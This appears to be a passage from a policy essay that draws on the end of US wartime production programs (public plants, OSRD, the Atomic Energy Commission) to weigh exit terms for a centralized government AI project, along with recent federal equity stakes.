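Military planners had put many new plants far from the big industrial cities, for security or because suitable land was available. Garin and Rothbaum use these locations to estimate the plants' long-run effects. They leave out the 100 largest manufacturing counties, adjust for population, and compare 90 counties that received at least $10 million of new public plants with about 1,400 that received none. The two groups had similar incomes and industries before the war.

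By 1970 the counties with plants had 30 percent more manufacturing jobs, 20 percent more people and 7 to 8 percent higher family incomes. Garin and Rothbaum also used tax returns to follow people born in these counties before the war, wherever they later lived. Men from the counties with plants earned about $1,200 more a year in 2020 dollars, or roughly 2.5 percent more. Men from the poorest families gained about $1,800. Women's own earnings did not rise, and plants that cost less than $10 million had no detectable effect.

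This is good evidence that the large plants helped the places around them, but not that they made the whole country richer, because some of the jobs and people might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Taylor Jaworski's 2017 study of wartime investment in the South found no lasting growth in manufacturing there. Garin and Rothbaum, who counted only large new public plants, found that the South gained about as much as other regions.

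AI data centers are unlikely to have similar effects. The wartime plants offered thousands of well-paid jobs to people without much education, at a time of strong unions and little foreign competition. A data center needs few workers once it is built. Garin and Rothbaum also find that more recent factory openings did not raise local wages the way the wartime plants did.

### What closed and what stayed

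Vannevar Bush had always meant OSRD, the wartime research agency, to be temporary, and it closed in 1947. The military, the public health service and later the National Science Foundation kept up its practice of paying universities for research. Gross and Sampat credit OSRD with laying the foundation for postwar American innovation policy.

A 2023 study used patents to look for long-run effects of wartime research contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Counties where a larger share of wartime patents in a field came from OSRD contracts produced more patents in that field after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. These counties also gained more high-technology firms and jobs. OSRD chose places with strong laboratories, which might have pulled ahead anyway, so the comparison depends on whether these places were already growing faster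 before the war.

The atomic bomb program became a permanent federal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all bomb material and all the plants that produced it. The Act also barred patents on atomic weapons and ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. The Commission took over the Manhattan Project's property on January 1, 1947. In 1954 Congress let companies build and own nuclear power reactors, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons.

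### Whether emergency powers ever fully recede

Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments take on new powers in a crisis and give up only some of them afterward, so they end up larger, or with more authority, than they would have been without the crisis. He compares this to a ratchet. Agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have gained, courts set precedents, and the public gets used to a larger role for government.

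| Wartime measure | What happened to it | Does it support Higgs? |
|---|---|---|
| WPB production controls | Mostly gone in 1945, partly revived from 1950 | Partly |
| Price controls | Mostly gone in 1946, revived in 1951 | Partly |
| Aluminum plants | Sold or leased, with more competition than before the war | No |
| Synthetic rubber plants | Public until 1955 | Only for a decade |
| OSRD | Closed, but federal research funding continued | Partly |
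| Income tax on most workers | Permanent | Yes |
| Atomic weapons monopoly | Permanent | Yes, though the Cold War also explains it |

Taxes support Higgs's argument most clearly. According to Henderson, federal revenue fell only from $44.4 billion in 1945 to $41.4 billion in 1948. The 1948 figure was about 15 percent of national output, roughly twice the share in 1940. Employers also kept deducting income tax from wages, a practice that became general in 1943.

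In 1948, three years after the fighting stopped, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could still use its war powers to control rents, because the war had caused the housing shortage. Two years later the Defense Production Act restored priorities and allocations for the Korean War, and in 1951 officials brought back a version of the Controlled Materials Plan. They could do this quickly because many of the people who had run the original plan were still available.

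Total government spending fits Higgs's ratchet argument less well, since its share of output was hardly higher in the late 1940s than before the war. It grew in the 1950s, mainly because of the Cold War. That is a different explanation from a ratchet, though it is hard to know how the government would have responded to the Soviet Union if it had never fought Germany and Japan.

The government gave up aluminum plants readily because companies wanted them and could use them safely. It kept weapons plants that had no other customers, and kept the bomb because it considered the technology too dangerous to hand over. The most advanced AI models have a large civilian market, which would create pressure to release them, but they could also be dangerous enough that officials would insist on keeping them.

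### Why an AI project would be harder to end

An AI project would have no clear equivalent of Japan's surrender. Even the surrender did not end the formal state of war with Japan, which lasted until 1952. If the goal were artificial general intelligence, experts might disagree about whether the project had reached it. The project's director could then argue that the country still needed the project to protect its lead or to build something more powerful.

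The main product of a centralized AI project, its model weights, would also be easy to copy. When officials sold an aluminum plant to Reynolds, Alcoa could not use that plant too. An AI project could give the same weights to five companies instead of choosing between them. But it could not reliably take the weights back, because any of the companies might keep a hidden copy. The government could also keep a hidden copy after promising to give up control.

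Weights alone would not restore competition. The companies would also need chips to run the model, and the training methods and experienced staff to build its successor. If three labs received identical weights but one got most of the project's chips, that lab would probably soon be far ahead. Kaiser and Reynolds similarly needed Alcoa's patents, as well as aluminum plants, to compete.

Investors would be another obstacle, since the AI industry depends on financial markets in the way Tooze describes. Car companies were eager to return to making cars in 1945. Aircraft makers had fewer civilian customers, and they were soon asking Washington for more orders, as the military bought fewer than 2,000 aircraft in 1946, down from tens of thousands a year during the war. AI companies have many civilian customers, but a lab that gave them up to work for the project might behave more like an aircraft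 maker than a car company.

### Comparing possible exit terms

A law that created an AI project could include several ways to end it.

| Exit term | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The project's powers lapse unless Congress votes to renew them | Congress may renew them out of habit, or let them lapse at a dangerous moment |
| Trigger | The powers lapse when an outside panel finds that a stated condition holds | The condition may be vague, and the project may control the evidence |
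| Transfer of weights | Several companies receive the models | Nobody can reliably undo the transfer |
| Divestment | The government sells its shares, chips and data centers | A rushed sale may bring a low price or strengthen one company |

An expiry date is the simplest and probably the most useful legal provision for ending a centralized AI project. Supporters would have to win a vote to keep the project going, whereas under a permanent law its opponents would have to win one to close it. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act dozens of times, so a date alone may not end the project, but each renewal would at least give Congress a chance to demand information or change the terms. The law could allow a few months for an orderly shutdown, so that a delayed vote did not leave the model weights unguarded.

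Triggers are better suited to ending specific powers than to ending the whole project. For example, the power to ration chips could lapse once companies had gone six months without long delays in buying them. An outside panel could check this from delivery records. A trigger such as "the danger from foreign AI has passed" would be much harder to write, because intelligence agencies might keep the evidence secret and some danger would always remain.

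The rules for transferring weights should depend on how dangerous a model is. Companies could receive models that had passed independent safety tests, along with the methods needed to improve them. The government could keep a more dangerous model under guard or delete it. Deletion would be hard to verify, but outside inspectors could confirm that known copies were gone and watch for large computers running the model. The law would need to set these rules before the project started, while the labs still had their own weights and staff to bargain with.

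Selling the equipment would be more urgent than it was in 1945. Suppose a data center costs $50 billion and loses 30 percent of its value each year as better chips appear. After three years of argument about who should buy it, it would be worth about $17 billion. The government could take ten years to sell the rubber plants because rubber-making technology changed much more slowly. Officials could still follow the aluminum example by limiting how much of the equipment the largest company can buy.

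Suppliers would also need cancellation terms like those in the Contract Settlement Act. A memory maker that had built a factory for the project could then recover its costs if the orders stopped, and would have less reason to lobby for continuing them. These terms would be expensive, but the cost would be easier to estimate before anyone signed the contracts.

### Washington's shares in 2026

The government has recently been buying stakes in companies without deciding how it will give them up. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, in industries such as chips, minerals and nuclear energy. *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (Smitson, 2026) counted 34 deals at the start of October.

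The first deal was with Intel. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion, and became its largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid. Klaassen argues that, unlike earlier bailouts, these deals are attempts to gain control "without an exit strategy". A bailout has a natural end, because the government can sell its shares once the company recovers. But even if Intel became very profitable, officials might still want to influence where it built its factories.

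Smitson thinks the Pentagon's stake in a tungsten company resembles a golden share, which lets its owner veto certain decisions. Such a share can give the government a lot of control for very little money, so selling it would raise little cash and officials would have little financial reason to do so.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes, arguing that critics overlook their civic benefits. If a stake is meant to give citizens a lasting share of the profits, selling it as soon as possible would defeat that purpose. But the government can keep the income without keeping a veto. A law for an AI project could let a public fund hold nonvoting shares indefinitely, while any golden share or power to direct research would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it.
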